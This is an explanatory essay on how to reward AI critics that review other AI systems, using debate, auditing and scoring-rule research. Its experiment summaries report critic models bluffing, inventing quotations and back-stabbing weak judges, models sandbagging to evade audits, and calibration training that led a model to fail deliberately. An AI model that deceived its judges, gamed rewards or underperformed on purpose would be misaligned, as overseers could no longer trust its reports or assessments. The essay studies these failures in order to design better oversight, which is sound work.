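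This balance depended on the word limits. In early runs without them, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. With a 150-word limit, the critic already used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the exchange, though the generator's accuracy held steady. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained to debate will probably learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them. But a word limit also keeps a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. A counter-advocate could do little in 100 words if it had to take a manager through months of purchasing records.

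The critic behaved much worse when the judge was weaker. The researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The critic then mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the generator's solution, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes. The reward was still 1 − *r*, but bluffing now worked because the judge checked less.

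Some critics in the weak-judge runs also had instructions to mislead the judge. Training did not stop them from inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept believing them. By contrast, generators told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. The researchers suggest that generators could win more easily by solving a problem than by defending a wrong answer. A critic facing a correct solution has no honest way to win, which may be why the same kind of reward corrected the generators' behavior but not the critics'.

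### Letting the generator reply, and allowing draws

In another version, the generator could answer the critique before the judge voted, and it earned the same *r* for its reply as for its solution. This brought no benefit with the standard judge, which was already doing well. With the weakened judge, the reply made the verdicts more reliable and raised the generator's accuracy almost to the level it had reached with the standard judge and no reply. In one exchange, the critic vaguely urged the judge to examine a calculus step that was correct. The generator explained the step, and the judge accepted the solution.

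The generator also learned to sometimes use capitals in its replies and accuse the critic of misconduct, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without a reply. This suggests that letting the AI under review reply can partly make up for a weak judge, if that AI is able and willing to defend itself.

A critic that can only win or lose has little reason to admit that a solution is sound. Allowing draws gives it another option, but in preliminary runs the results were similar to or worse than those from training with no critic. This may be because a draw can suit both players. If a draw gave each player half the reward, a critic with a weak objection and a generator with a doubtful answer would both gain by agreeing to one, and neither would have much reason to expose the other's mistakes. Giving the generator a smaller reward for a draw might work better, but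 these runs don't establish that.

### Rewarding the critic for the truth

The critic's reward levelled off fairly early. When the researchers matched each version of the critic against earlier and later versions of the generator, they saw clear progress only during about the first quarter of training. To find out whether the critic could do better, they held the generator fixed and trained the critic in two other ways, both using the true answers.

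When the critic was rewarded for being right about the solution, it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, including on problems it had not seen in training. The other reward depended on the judge reaching the correct verdict, so the critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

Suppose the purchasing agent is sound and the counter-advocate rates it as sound, but the manager corrects it anyway. Under a verdict reward, the counter-advocate would get full reward for the manager's mistake. It would also get full reward if it were rewarded for being right, because its own assessment was correct. It would get no reward if it were rewarded for convincing the manager of the truth.

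The model's success as a classifier shows that it could learn to recognise many correct solutions. The 1 − *r* reward, and not just poor mathematics, is therefore at least partly why it did not concede late in debate training. Its slow progress on convincing the judge is harder to interpret. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade. The scores under the two rewards are not directly comparable, and the researchers did not study the critics' arguments in detail. Still, a critic rewarded according to the judge's conclusion can lose its reward because of the judge's failings, and belief-change rewards have the same problem.

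### When the judge began rejecting right answers

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with a more worrying result. The generator and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The debates used the harder problems from a standard competition mathematics set. In the longer version of the debate, the generator replied to the critique and the critic then gave the final reply.

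The generator's accuracy rose throughout training, ending between the levels reached by consultancy and by training on true answers. But after the first 50 steps of the longer debate, the judge became far less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more right answers. The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. It often began by saying that the solution appeared correct, then denounced it in its final turn, when the generator could no longer respond. The researchers call this a "back-stab". When they used a judge as capable as the debaters, it also rejected more right answers over time, but the increase was slower and smaller.

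The researchers are cautious about the generator's improvement because the results come from a single random seed and they had spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy. They think the critic's behaviour may be the more important finding.

Even though the judge got worse, the generator kept improving because the training compared eight attempts at each question and reinforced those that earned more reward than the average. If the judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, right answers still earn more on average, so the generator learns to give them.

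A review of an AI system doesn't have this protection, because the company acts on each verdict. If the manager cleared only 20% of sound purchasing agents and 5% of faulty ones, a hundred reviews would produce 72 needless corrections and an average of 0.5 missed faults. The total loss would be 74, compared with 40 if the company had not appointed a counter-advocate. A critic that is useful for training a generator can therefore still be harmful in a review.

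Wells and colleagues blame the debate's design, which rewarded the critic for every rejection but never for honesty, and let it speak last. They suggest penalising the critic heavily when the generator can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They do not know whether such changes would solve the problem or lead the critic to use subtler tricks.

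Speaking last cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's critic also spoke last in the two-turn version and the standard judge stayed fairly reliable. DeepMind's critics had at most 150 words, while each turn in the other experiment could run to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words). The problems also differed in difficulty. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, which they think is why the other team restricted the model's reasoning. A critic has fewer real errors to find when most solutions are correct, and this may have made unfounded objections more attractive.

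### Critics that were not trained to win

Critics can also help when nothing rewards them for winning. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let the critic agree or disagree with a proposed answer, and trained no models. They paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual pattern puzzles.

Macro-F1 measures the judge's performance. The F1 score for each verdict combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how often it gives that verdict when it should. Macro-F1 averages the scores for the two verdicts, so a judge cannot do well by accepting everything. The table compares debate with consultancy. Its last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of correct verdicts.

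| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (percentage points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
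| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, but it remained significant.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic had almost no advantage over a judge that saw only the answer. Those judges also checked less when there was a critic, and tended to summarise its claims instead. In all five pairings, a model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone was not enough for debate to help. The experiment can't show how much the critic's advantage and the judge's checking each matter separately, because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two.

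Where critics helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. In a review, that would mean fewer missed faults with little increase in needless corrections. When the critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong answers and seldom invented objections. The critics trained by Wells and colleagues did the opposite. A plausible reason is that the critics here were not rewarded for winning, although the models and tasks also differed.

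Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Adding rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairings where debate helped. On programming problems, a second unopposed advocate did not substitute for the critic, because it added argument but no independent check.

A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about this work, objected that the method was closer to an elaborate grader than to adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial and said they wanted to test zero-sum and mixed rewards. Their results therefore show how much a fairly honest critic can contribute, but not which reward would produce such a critic.

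Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* (2026) tests the pressure to win more directly, by selecting arguments instead of training a model. For each question, the group generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every combination. A best-of-10 critic submits whichever of ten critiques leaves the judge least convinced by the solution. This selection imitates part of the effect of rewarding a model for the judge's verdict.

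On programming problems and formal proofs, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone made them more convincing but less accurate. An ordinary critic reduced this problem, and replacing it with a best-of-10 critic barely changed accuracy. Letting the generator reply helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with formal proofs, where giving the generator extra room to think was more useful.

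Selecting winning critiques produced no clear gain, but this only slightly weakens the case for verdict rewards. Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions in its main experiments and could not rule out a small benefit or harm. Its critics also had no private reasoning, so they often raised and withdrew several false objections before finding a real flaw. By then, the judge might have stopped trusting them.

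The result also seems to conflict with DeepMind's, in which untrained critics were no better than having no critic. The reason may be that DeepMind's generator went through many rounds of training and could have learned to get past a critic that never changed. That kind of learning can't happen when solutions are selected from a fixed set. A company that uses the same counter-advocate for years could face the same problem as DeepMind, because newer purchasing agents may learn which accusations it tends to make and how to answer them.

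### From mathematics problems to purchasing agents

None of these studies involved a decision to shut down or retrain a system. They used mathematics, programming and puzzles because the researchers could check every answer. They could not check an accusation that a purchasing agent meant to deceive its owner against a known answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones in such cases.

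The critics also had the whole solution in front of them. They had to think about it, but they did not have to decide which supplier's accounts to request or keep searching logs after finding nothing. The main economic argument for a verdict reward is that it motivates that kind of search, and these experiments barely test that argument.

Faults were also far more common than in the purchasing case. Even at its best, the generator got about a quarter of its answers to the DeepMind problems wrong. If faults were that common among purchasing agents, only a third of the corrections prompted by the original comparison would be unnecessary, instead of nine in fifteen.

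## Paying for accuracy: scoring rules and the weak motive to search

Rewarding a counter-advocate for the accuracy of its stated probability gives it a reason to admit that a system is sound, which it lacks if its reward depends on the verdict. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to recognise many correct solutions under a similar reward. The company must know the truth before it can give this reward. A shutdown often prevents it from finding out, but suppose that it always does eventually.

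### Why stating one's real belief pays best

Let *r* be the stated probability, and let *y* be 1 if the agent has the fault and 0 if it is sound. Under the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for forecasts in 1950, the counter-advocate earns

1 − (*r* − *y*)².

If its real belief is *q*, it expects to earn

*q*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*²) = 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)².

Only the last term depends on *r*, and it disappears when *r* = *q*. For example, if the counter-advocate's belief is 0.40 after it sees a mismatch between the agent's reports and the suppliers' accounts, stating 0.40 scores 0.76 on average, while stating 0.90 scores 0.51. A scoring rule is proper if no other number has a higher expected score than one's real belief, and strictly proper if every other number has a lower expected score.

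The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, and gives ln *r* for a faulty agent and ln(1 − *r*) for a sound one. Unlike the Brier score, it has no lower limit. A counter-advocate that states 0 for a faulty agent loses 1 under the Brier score but scores minus infinity under the logarithmic score, so a company using the logarithmic score would have to forbid extreme probabilities.

Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, cover the general case. In their 2005 technical report of the same title, the proper rules for a yes-or-no question have the form

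*S*(*r*, 1) = *G*(*r*) + (1 − *r*)*G*′(*r*) and *S*(*r*, 0) = *G*(*r*) − *rG*′(*r*),

where *G* is a convex curve (one that never bends downward) and *G*′ is its slope. Stating *r* selects the line that touches the curve at *r*. The payment is the height of that line at 1 if the agent is faulty and at 0 if it is sound, so someone who believes *q* expects the height of the line at *q*. A convex curve never falls below these lines, so the best choice is the line that touches it at *q*. For the Brier score, *G*(*r*) = 1 − *r*(1 − *r*).

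Under these rules, honest reports earn the highest expected score, but small exaggerations lower it only slightly. Suppose the counter-advocate believes the probability is 0.15, and the manager corrects the agent whenever the reported probability is above 0.20. Reporting just over 0.20 changes the decision and lowers the counter-advocate's expected score by about 0.0025. A red team that wants a reputation for striking findings might accept that loss.

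### Why the motive to search is weak

A counter-advocate that does no work can report the fault's base rate *p* in every review and expect a Brier score of 1 − *p*(1 − *p*). One that always knows the truth scores 1. Perfect knowledge therefore raises the expected score by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 when one agent in ten has the fault and 0.0099 when one in a hundred does.

Imperfect evidence is worth much less. The original comparison with the suppliers' accounts raises the expected Brier score by only 0.016, although it saves the company 0.15. If both numbers are on the same scale, the counter-advocate will skip the comparison whenever the effort outweighs a gain of 0.016. A verdict reward of 1 would give the counter-advocate an expected gain of 0.15 from the comparison, but 0.09 of that would come from needless corrections.

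The gain also comes entirely from the faulty agents. Running the comparison raises the average score from 0.19 to 0.42 when the agent is faulty, but lowers it slightly, from 0.990 to 0.982, when the agent is sound. This is because an occasional innocent mismatch lowers the average more than the extra confidence in the other cases raises it. The agent is sound in nine reviews out of ten, and in those reviews a counter-advocate would have scored slightly better on average by not running the comparison.

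No other proper rule can do much better if scores must lie between 0 and 1. A counter-advocate that knows the truth states 1 for faulty agents and 0 for sound ones, and expects

*pS*(1, 1) + (1 − *p*)*S*(0, 0).

A red team that doesn't know the truth could state 0 every time and expect *pS*(0, 1) + (1 − *p*)*S*(0, 0). Under a proper rule, stating *p* earns at least as much. Knowing the truth therefore adds at most *p*[*S*(1, 1) − *S*(0, 1)] to the expected score, which cannot exceed *p*. The same comparison with stating 1 every time gives a second limit of (1 − *p*)[*S*(0, 0) − *S*(1, 0)], which cannot exceed 1 − *p*. So knowing the truth never adds more than the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*.

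Someone who calls every agent sound is already right nine times out of ten. Switching to a payment rule that doesn't reward honest reporting would not help, because whenever the payment depends only on the statement and the truth, a counter-advocate who has not investigated can say whatever an informed one would say about a sound agent.

### Larger stakes and rules designed to reward effort

Multiplying the payments would strengthen the motive to search but cost the company too much. The maximum Brier payment would have to be about 9.4 per review for the counter-advocate to run the comparison whenever doing so benefits the company. A counter-advocate that always stated a probability of 0.10 would then collect about 8.6 per review on average, while the company expects to lose only 0.4 per review without any counter-advocate.

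If the company paid only for improvement over the score for stating 0.10, the idle counter-advocate would earn nothing. But an honest one that stated 0.40 after an innocent mismatch would owe the company 1.4, and few contractors would accept such terms. A model can receive negative rewards without difficulty, but making its rewards larger may have no effect, because some training methods divide each reward by the spread of rewards across several attempts.

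*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) is about finding the rule that motivates the most effort for a fixed maximum payment. The research began because the usual scoring rules had failed to get students to work harder when reviewing each other's assignments. In the model, a forecaster either makes an effort and gets better information or stays with the base rate. The best rule with scores between 0 and 1 has a V-shaped *G* with its point at the base rate.

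For the purchasing agent, this rule needs only a choice between two statements. The company pays 1 if the counter-advocate says "above the base rate" and the agent is faulty, 1/9 if it says "below the base rate" and the agent is sound, and nothing otherwise. A counter-advocate that hasn't looked expects 0.10 from either statement. In general, searching is worth

E[max(*q* − *p*, 0)] / max(*p*, 1 − *p*),

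where *q* is the belief after the search and E is the average over possible results. For perfect knowledge this equals the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, so the rule reaches the limit exactly.

| Base rate | Knowing the truth, Brier | Knowing the truth, V-shaped | The comparison, Brier | The comparison, V-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.05 |
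| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.069 | 0.25 |

The V-shaped rule helps most when the evidence is imperfect, as it usually is. Li and colleagues prove that where the best rule gives a motive of *c*, the Brier score can give as little as *c*². They also show that no rule designed without knowledge of the base rate can guarantee much better than that, so a company that doesn't know how common the fault is would lose much of the advantage. When faults are rare, perfect knowledge can't be worth much more under the V-shaped rule than under the Brier score.

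The manager would also learn only whether the probability is above or below 0.10, when the decision depends on whether it is above 0.20. Moving the corner of the V to 0.20 solves this. The company then pays 1 for correctly saying "above 0.20" and a quarter for correctly saying "below". The comparison is now worth 0.0375 to the counter-advocate, a quarter of what it saves the company, because the payments have the same four-to-one ratio as the manager's losses. Multiplying the payments by four would make the counter-advocate's motive as strong as the company's, with a maximum payment of 4 instead of 9.4. A counter-advocate that believes the probability is 0.15 would also lose more by exaggerating, since saying "above" would lower its expected payment by 0.0625, compared with 0.0025 under the Brier score.

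The Brier score is less useful for this decision because it gives equal weight to every possible threshold, as Gneiting and Raftery explain. If the manager also wants an exact probability, the company can base a small part of the reward on a strictly proper scoring rule.

When a review covers several possible faults, adding up separate scores is a poor way to reward effort. Suppose there are ten possible faults, each as likely to be present as absent, and a search has a one-in-ten chance of settling each question. If the company adds ten scores with a combined maximum of 1, searching raises the counter-advocate's expected score by 0.05. If the counter-advocate can choose one question to be scored on after searching, the gain is about 0.33. But it can then stop as soon as it has settled one question, even if the answer is that the fault is absent. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional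 Effort* (2022) covers people who can choose which questions to work on, and uses threshold rules that can require several correct predictions.

### Seeded cases

The remaining option is to make faults more common. Testers can train some copies of the purchasing agent to hide failed orders, then mix them into the counter-advocate's work along with copies they know to be sound. If half the seeded cases are faulty, knowing the truth about them is worth 0.25 under the Brier score and 0.50 under the V-shaped rule. If a fault occurs in only one real agent in a hundred, seeding one review in five this way would raise the overall fault rate to 10.8%. The Brier value of knowing the truth would then rise from 0.0099 to 0.096, as long as the counter-advocate could not tell which cases were seeded.

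The manager has to adjust the counter-advocate's stated probability for the seeding. A counter-advocate trained on an even mix should state 0.86 after a mismatch, or odds of six to one. But the odds that a real agent has the fault start at one to nine instead of one to one, so the manager should divide the stated odds by nine. That gives odds of two to three, or the same 0.40 as before. A manager who used the 0.86 unadjusted would be far too ready to correct.

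If the counter-advocate can recognise seeded cases, it can investigate those and state the base rate for the rest. Recent work on planted faults in language models suggests that this is a real danger. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained for narrow purposes. Comparing their internal activity with that of the original models, even on unrelated text, revealed what the extra training had been about. The traces were much stronger than one would expect from ordinary training. The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible while preserving the planted behaviour.

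How faults are planted also affects which ones an auditor can find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool.

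That tool had the model continue many varied pieces of text without the chat format. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared when those models were trained harder not to confess. A counter-advocate that practised on models trained on documents could learn to detect how a behaviour was planted but remain poor at finding real faults. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so it also could not measure how often the agent would accuse a sound model.

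In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), one team prepared three sound models and two that sandbagged, meaning that they deliberately performed below their ability on some tests. The sound models had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which made them look suspicious. A second team, the auditors, stated a probability that each model was sandbagging. After 160 person-hours, they had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three sound models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

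Giving sound models harmless quirks is a good way to stop a counter-advocate from treating every sign of extra training as a fault. The exercise also shows that catching planted faults and recognizing sound systems are separate skills, though it involved only one team and too few models to give a reliable error rate.

That game did not use a proper scoring rule. To win, the auditors had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every sound model. An auditor who thought a model was 70% likely to be sandbagging could not win by reporting 70%, and so had a reason to round up or down. Under a Brier score, reporting 70% would have given that auditor the best expected score.

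Seeded faults also need to be as hard to find as the real ones. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried medical prediction models to find planted flaws. In all three runs, it found a reversed effect that changed predictions for only 1% of patients, because the changes were very large. It also missed another in all three runs that affected 18% of patients but changed their predictions much less. If testers plant only faults that cause large changes, the counter-advocate can score well without learning to find subtle ones.

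No auditor in these exercises was asked to distinguish planted faults from ones that arose on their own, so we don't know how well a counter-advocate could do this.

### Language models trained with scoring rules

Models do learn to report honest probabilities when training rewards them for it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with about seven billion parameters to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. Its reward was

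*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The table compares it with training for correct answers alone, using questions that required combining facts from several passages, some of which the researchers had removed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct.

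| Training and prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correct answers only, prompted to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR, told to skip the analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |

On math problems, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. The reward mattered more than the prompt. But a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is large, and a purchasing review would be unfamiliar to a model trained on trivia.

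Low calibration error also doesn't show that a model's probability estimates are informative. A counter-advocate that states 0.10 in every review is perfectly calibrated and has found nothing. The RLCR model had a mean squared error of 0.21 on the main task, compared with about 0.235 for stating its average success rate, 62.1%, every time. It had learned something about which answers were right, but much of its low calibration error could have come from learning that average.

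The experiment also gives a rough idea of how little careful thought increases this kind of reward. When the trained model skipped the analysis of its uncertainty, its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113, and its squared error rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. If the extra length were penalised by more than that difference, training would favour skipping the analysis. The experiment did not test whether a scoring rule makes a model search for evidence.

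The extra reward for correctness is necessary because the model chooses its own answer. Without that reward, a model can give an answer it knows is wrong, state zero confidence and get a perfect calibration score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. When they trained a three-billion-parameter model on the Brier or logarithmic score alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero, and it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

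Keeping the correctness reward but doubling the weight of the Brier term gave the model a reason to fail deliberately on hard questions. If its chance of being right is *q*, its expected reward for trying is *q* − 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is negative whenever *q* is below one half. On the hardest questions in one dataset, accuracy fell from 21% under the correctness reward to under 10%. With a single Brier term, the expected reward is *q*², so the model always gains from trying.

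A counter-advocate that writes its own accusations could exploit a reward for accuracy in a similar way. It could accuse the purchasing agent of something trivial but certainly true, state a probability of 1 and receive the maximum reward. A correctness bonus would make this more attractive. The company should therefore write the question itself and choose one whose answer affects the decision.

A company can also adapt the reward to its own threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the RLCR reward is twice the average score, across all confidence thresholds, of a system that answers when its confidence meets the threshold and otherwise abstains. Tan and colleagues prove that weighting the thresholds unequally can preserve the incentives for both correct answers and honest confidence. A company that corrects its AI when confidence exceeds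 0.20 could therefore put most of the weight near 0.20, just as it could move the corner of the V.

### A probability is not an argument

Suppose all of this works and the counter-advocate honestly tells the manager that the probability of a fault is 0.40. The manager knows enough to correct the agent but doesn't know the reasons behind the estimate. If the company chooses retraining, its engineers need to know which failures the agent hides and when. The agent also can't respond to a probability alone, so an innocent explanation, such as a delivery logged a day late, may never come up.

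The manager may also struggle to combine the number with other evidence. Suppose a supplier has complained to the manager, and such complaints are three times as likely with a faulty agent. The probability stays at 0.40 if the counter-advocate already took the complaint into account, but rises to about 0.67 if it did not and the complaint is independent of the mismatch. The manager can tell which is right only by seeing the reasons behind the number.

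An accuracy reward gives the counter-advocate no motive to supply those reasons, and writing them down takes effort. *RL-ARC* (2026) trains models to state confidence in their reasoning as well as in their answers, but that gives the manager a second number to trust without an explanation. Taylor and colleagues made explanation a separate condition for winning by requiring auditors who accused a model to support the accusation with evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. A company could do the same, but it would need someone to grade the evidence, and the counter-advocate would then have a reason to tailor its writing to the grader.

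## Scoring a case for shutdown when the outcome is never seen

Once the company has shut the purchasing agent down, nobody can see whether it would have kept hiding failed orders, so an accuracy reward has no outcome to use. Retraining reveals little more, because the company then sees how the new version behaves, and that version would be expected to behave well even if the old one had been sound. The company eventually learns whether an agent was sound only if the manager leaves it alone.

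### How winning removes the test

Suppose the company pays a flat fee for each review and deducts the squared error, (*r* − *y*)², once it learns the truth. If it always learns the truth, this gives the same incentives as the Brier score. But if it deducts nothing when the manager corrects the agent, the counter-advocate has a reason to exaggerate. A counter-advocate that has not investigated and honestly states 0.10 expects to lose 0.09. If it states 0.90 instead, the manager corrects the agent and it loses nothing. If it did this in every review, a manager who believed its reports would correct 90 sound agents in a hundred reviews, for a loss of 90 compared with 40 without a counter-advocate. None of these errors would appear in the company's records.

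Giving no reward for untested cases creates the opposite problem. If the counter-advocate scores 1 − (*r* − *y*)² when the outcome is seen and zero otherwise, it gets zero whenever it wins a shutdown. Suppose it finds a mismatch and believes the probability of a fault is 0.40. Reporting 0.40 leads to a shutdown and a score of zero, while reporting just under 0.20 keeps the agent running and scores about 0.72 on average.

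A payment between these extremes works better. Someone who believes the probability is exactly 0.20 expects a Brier score of 0.84. If the company pays a flat 0.84 for every correction, the counter-advocate earns the most by reporting a number below 0.20 when its belief is below 0.20, and a number above 0.20 otherwise. But every number above 0.20 then earns the same, so it has no reason to distinguish 0.25 from 0.95. It may also be wrong in good faith. If it mistakes late deliveries for concealment, it will keep recommending correction, and the company will never see an outcome that reveals the mistake.

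Economists have studied this problem in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Experts forecast what would follow from each option, the decision maker picks the option that looks best, and forecasts about the other options don't count. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. If she reports both beliefs truthfully, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she reports her true belief about solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which she thinks is the worse investment, and she expects to earn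 2/9 for improving the solar forecast.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the decision maker always picks the best-looking option, no scoring rule can make honesty about every option the uniquely best policy.

### Leaving some condemned agents running

Chen and colleagues restore honesty by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the score by that chance. They compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the marks for the chosen question by that chance. Each student's expected grade is then the same as if the assistant had marked everything.

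In the purchasing case, the company could correct 95% of condemned agents (those with a stated probability above 0.20) and let a random 5% run on in containment, where a person approves each order and checks it with the supplier. Deductions for the contained agents count 20 times. After a mismatch, a counter-advocate that honestly states 0.40 loses 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 if a contained agent proves faulty and 20 × 0.16 = 3.2 if it proves sound. Its expected loss is

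0.05 × (0.4 × 7.2 + 0.6 × 3.2) = 0.24,

which is what it would be if the company always learned the truth. Stating 0.90 would raise the expected loss to 0.49, mainly because of a 3% chance of losing 16.2.

The drawback is that the reward becomes very noisy. The table shows the deduction for an honest report of 0.40, assuming the original comparison condemns 150 agents in a thousand reviews.

| Share of condemned agents that run on | Multiplier | Standard deviation of the deduction | Largest deduction | Agents contained per 1,000 reviews |
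|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 150 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.53 | 1.8 | 30 |
| 5% | 20 | 1.13 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 2.58 | 36 | 1.5 |

A model can average out some of this noise over many practice cases, but a red team that condemns fifteen agents in a hundred reviews has a 46% chance of never facing a test at the 5% rate. The noise can also discourage warnings. Chen and colleagues assume that experts care only about their average earnings, but a cautious contractor might state just under 0.20 after a mismatch, because that raises its expected loss only from 0.24 to 0.28 and avoids the small chance of a very large deduction. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in an earlier paper, *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, that the decision maker's worst-case loss grows without limit as the chance of any option approaches zero, so a company can't avoid the problem by making containment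 extremely rare.

Letting an agent run after it has been marked for correction is also dangerous, though only slightly in this example. When the probability of a fault is 0.40, the average loss is 1.6 if the agent is left running and 0.6 if it is corrected. Even if containment did nothing to limit the harm, the 5% rule would add only about 0.75 to the total loss over a hundred reviews. The calculation would be very different for a system that could do irreversible damage.

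The manager must also be willing to run an agent that they have just decided to correct. Chen and colleagues call such a commitment "possibly noncredible". If the counter-advocate expects the manager to back out, it can exaggerate safely. An automatic lottery would help, but running the agent in containment may still give the wrong answer. An agent that hides failed orders when nobody is looking may report them when a person checks each one, and the company would then penalise the counter-advocate for a correct warning.

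*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) points out that randomising doesn't help if the counter-advocate wants a particular decision for its own reasons. A red team might want a shutdown for the sake of its reputation. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating experts when the decision goes against their interests. If a correction were worth 0.10 to the red team, the company could pay it 0.10 whenever the agent stayed in use. But the company would have to know that figure, and it would still need an outcome to score the forecast.

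### Paying a share of the company's results

The company may not need to know whether a correction was necessary if it asks only for a recommendation. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an option and forecasts its results for a client who always follows the recommendation. They find that the client should give or sell the expert shares in the client's results. If the client sells the shares at a range of prices, the number the expert buys also shows how well the expert expects the recommended option to turn out.

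Let the value of having no purchasing agent be 0. A sound agent left running is then worth 1 and a faulty one is worth −4, which matches the costs of the manager's two possible mistakes. A counter-advocate with one share and a belief *p* expects 0 from a shutdown and

(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 1 − 5*p*

from leaving the agent alone. It will therefore recommend a shutdown when *p* is above 0.20, exactly as the manager would want. The company never has to find out whether the agent it shut down was faulty, because it already knows the value of having no agent.

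A full share also makes the original comparison worth 0.15 to the counter-advocate, which is all that it saves the company. A tenth of a share makes it worth only 0.015, about the same as under the Brier score. But unless the counter-advocate had to pay for a full share, it could collect an average of 0.5 per review by always recommending that the company leave the agent alone. Shares also work only if the losses from faulty agents eventually appear in the accounts, and they may not when the fault is that the agent hides losses.

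Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if the client also rewards accurate forecasts of anything beyond the recommended option's expected value, the recommendation will be distorted. The expert would favour options whose results are easy to predict. The results of a shutdown are especially easy to predict because the agent places no orders afterwards, so a counter-advocate rewarded for accurate forecasts of what happens next would have a reason to recommend one.

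Their results also imply that, in general, no expert should profit when the client's project fails. This rules out giving a counter-advocate a bonus when the manager ignores its warning and the agent then does damage. Such a bonus would reward the counter-advocate for finding a fault and then arguing the case badly.

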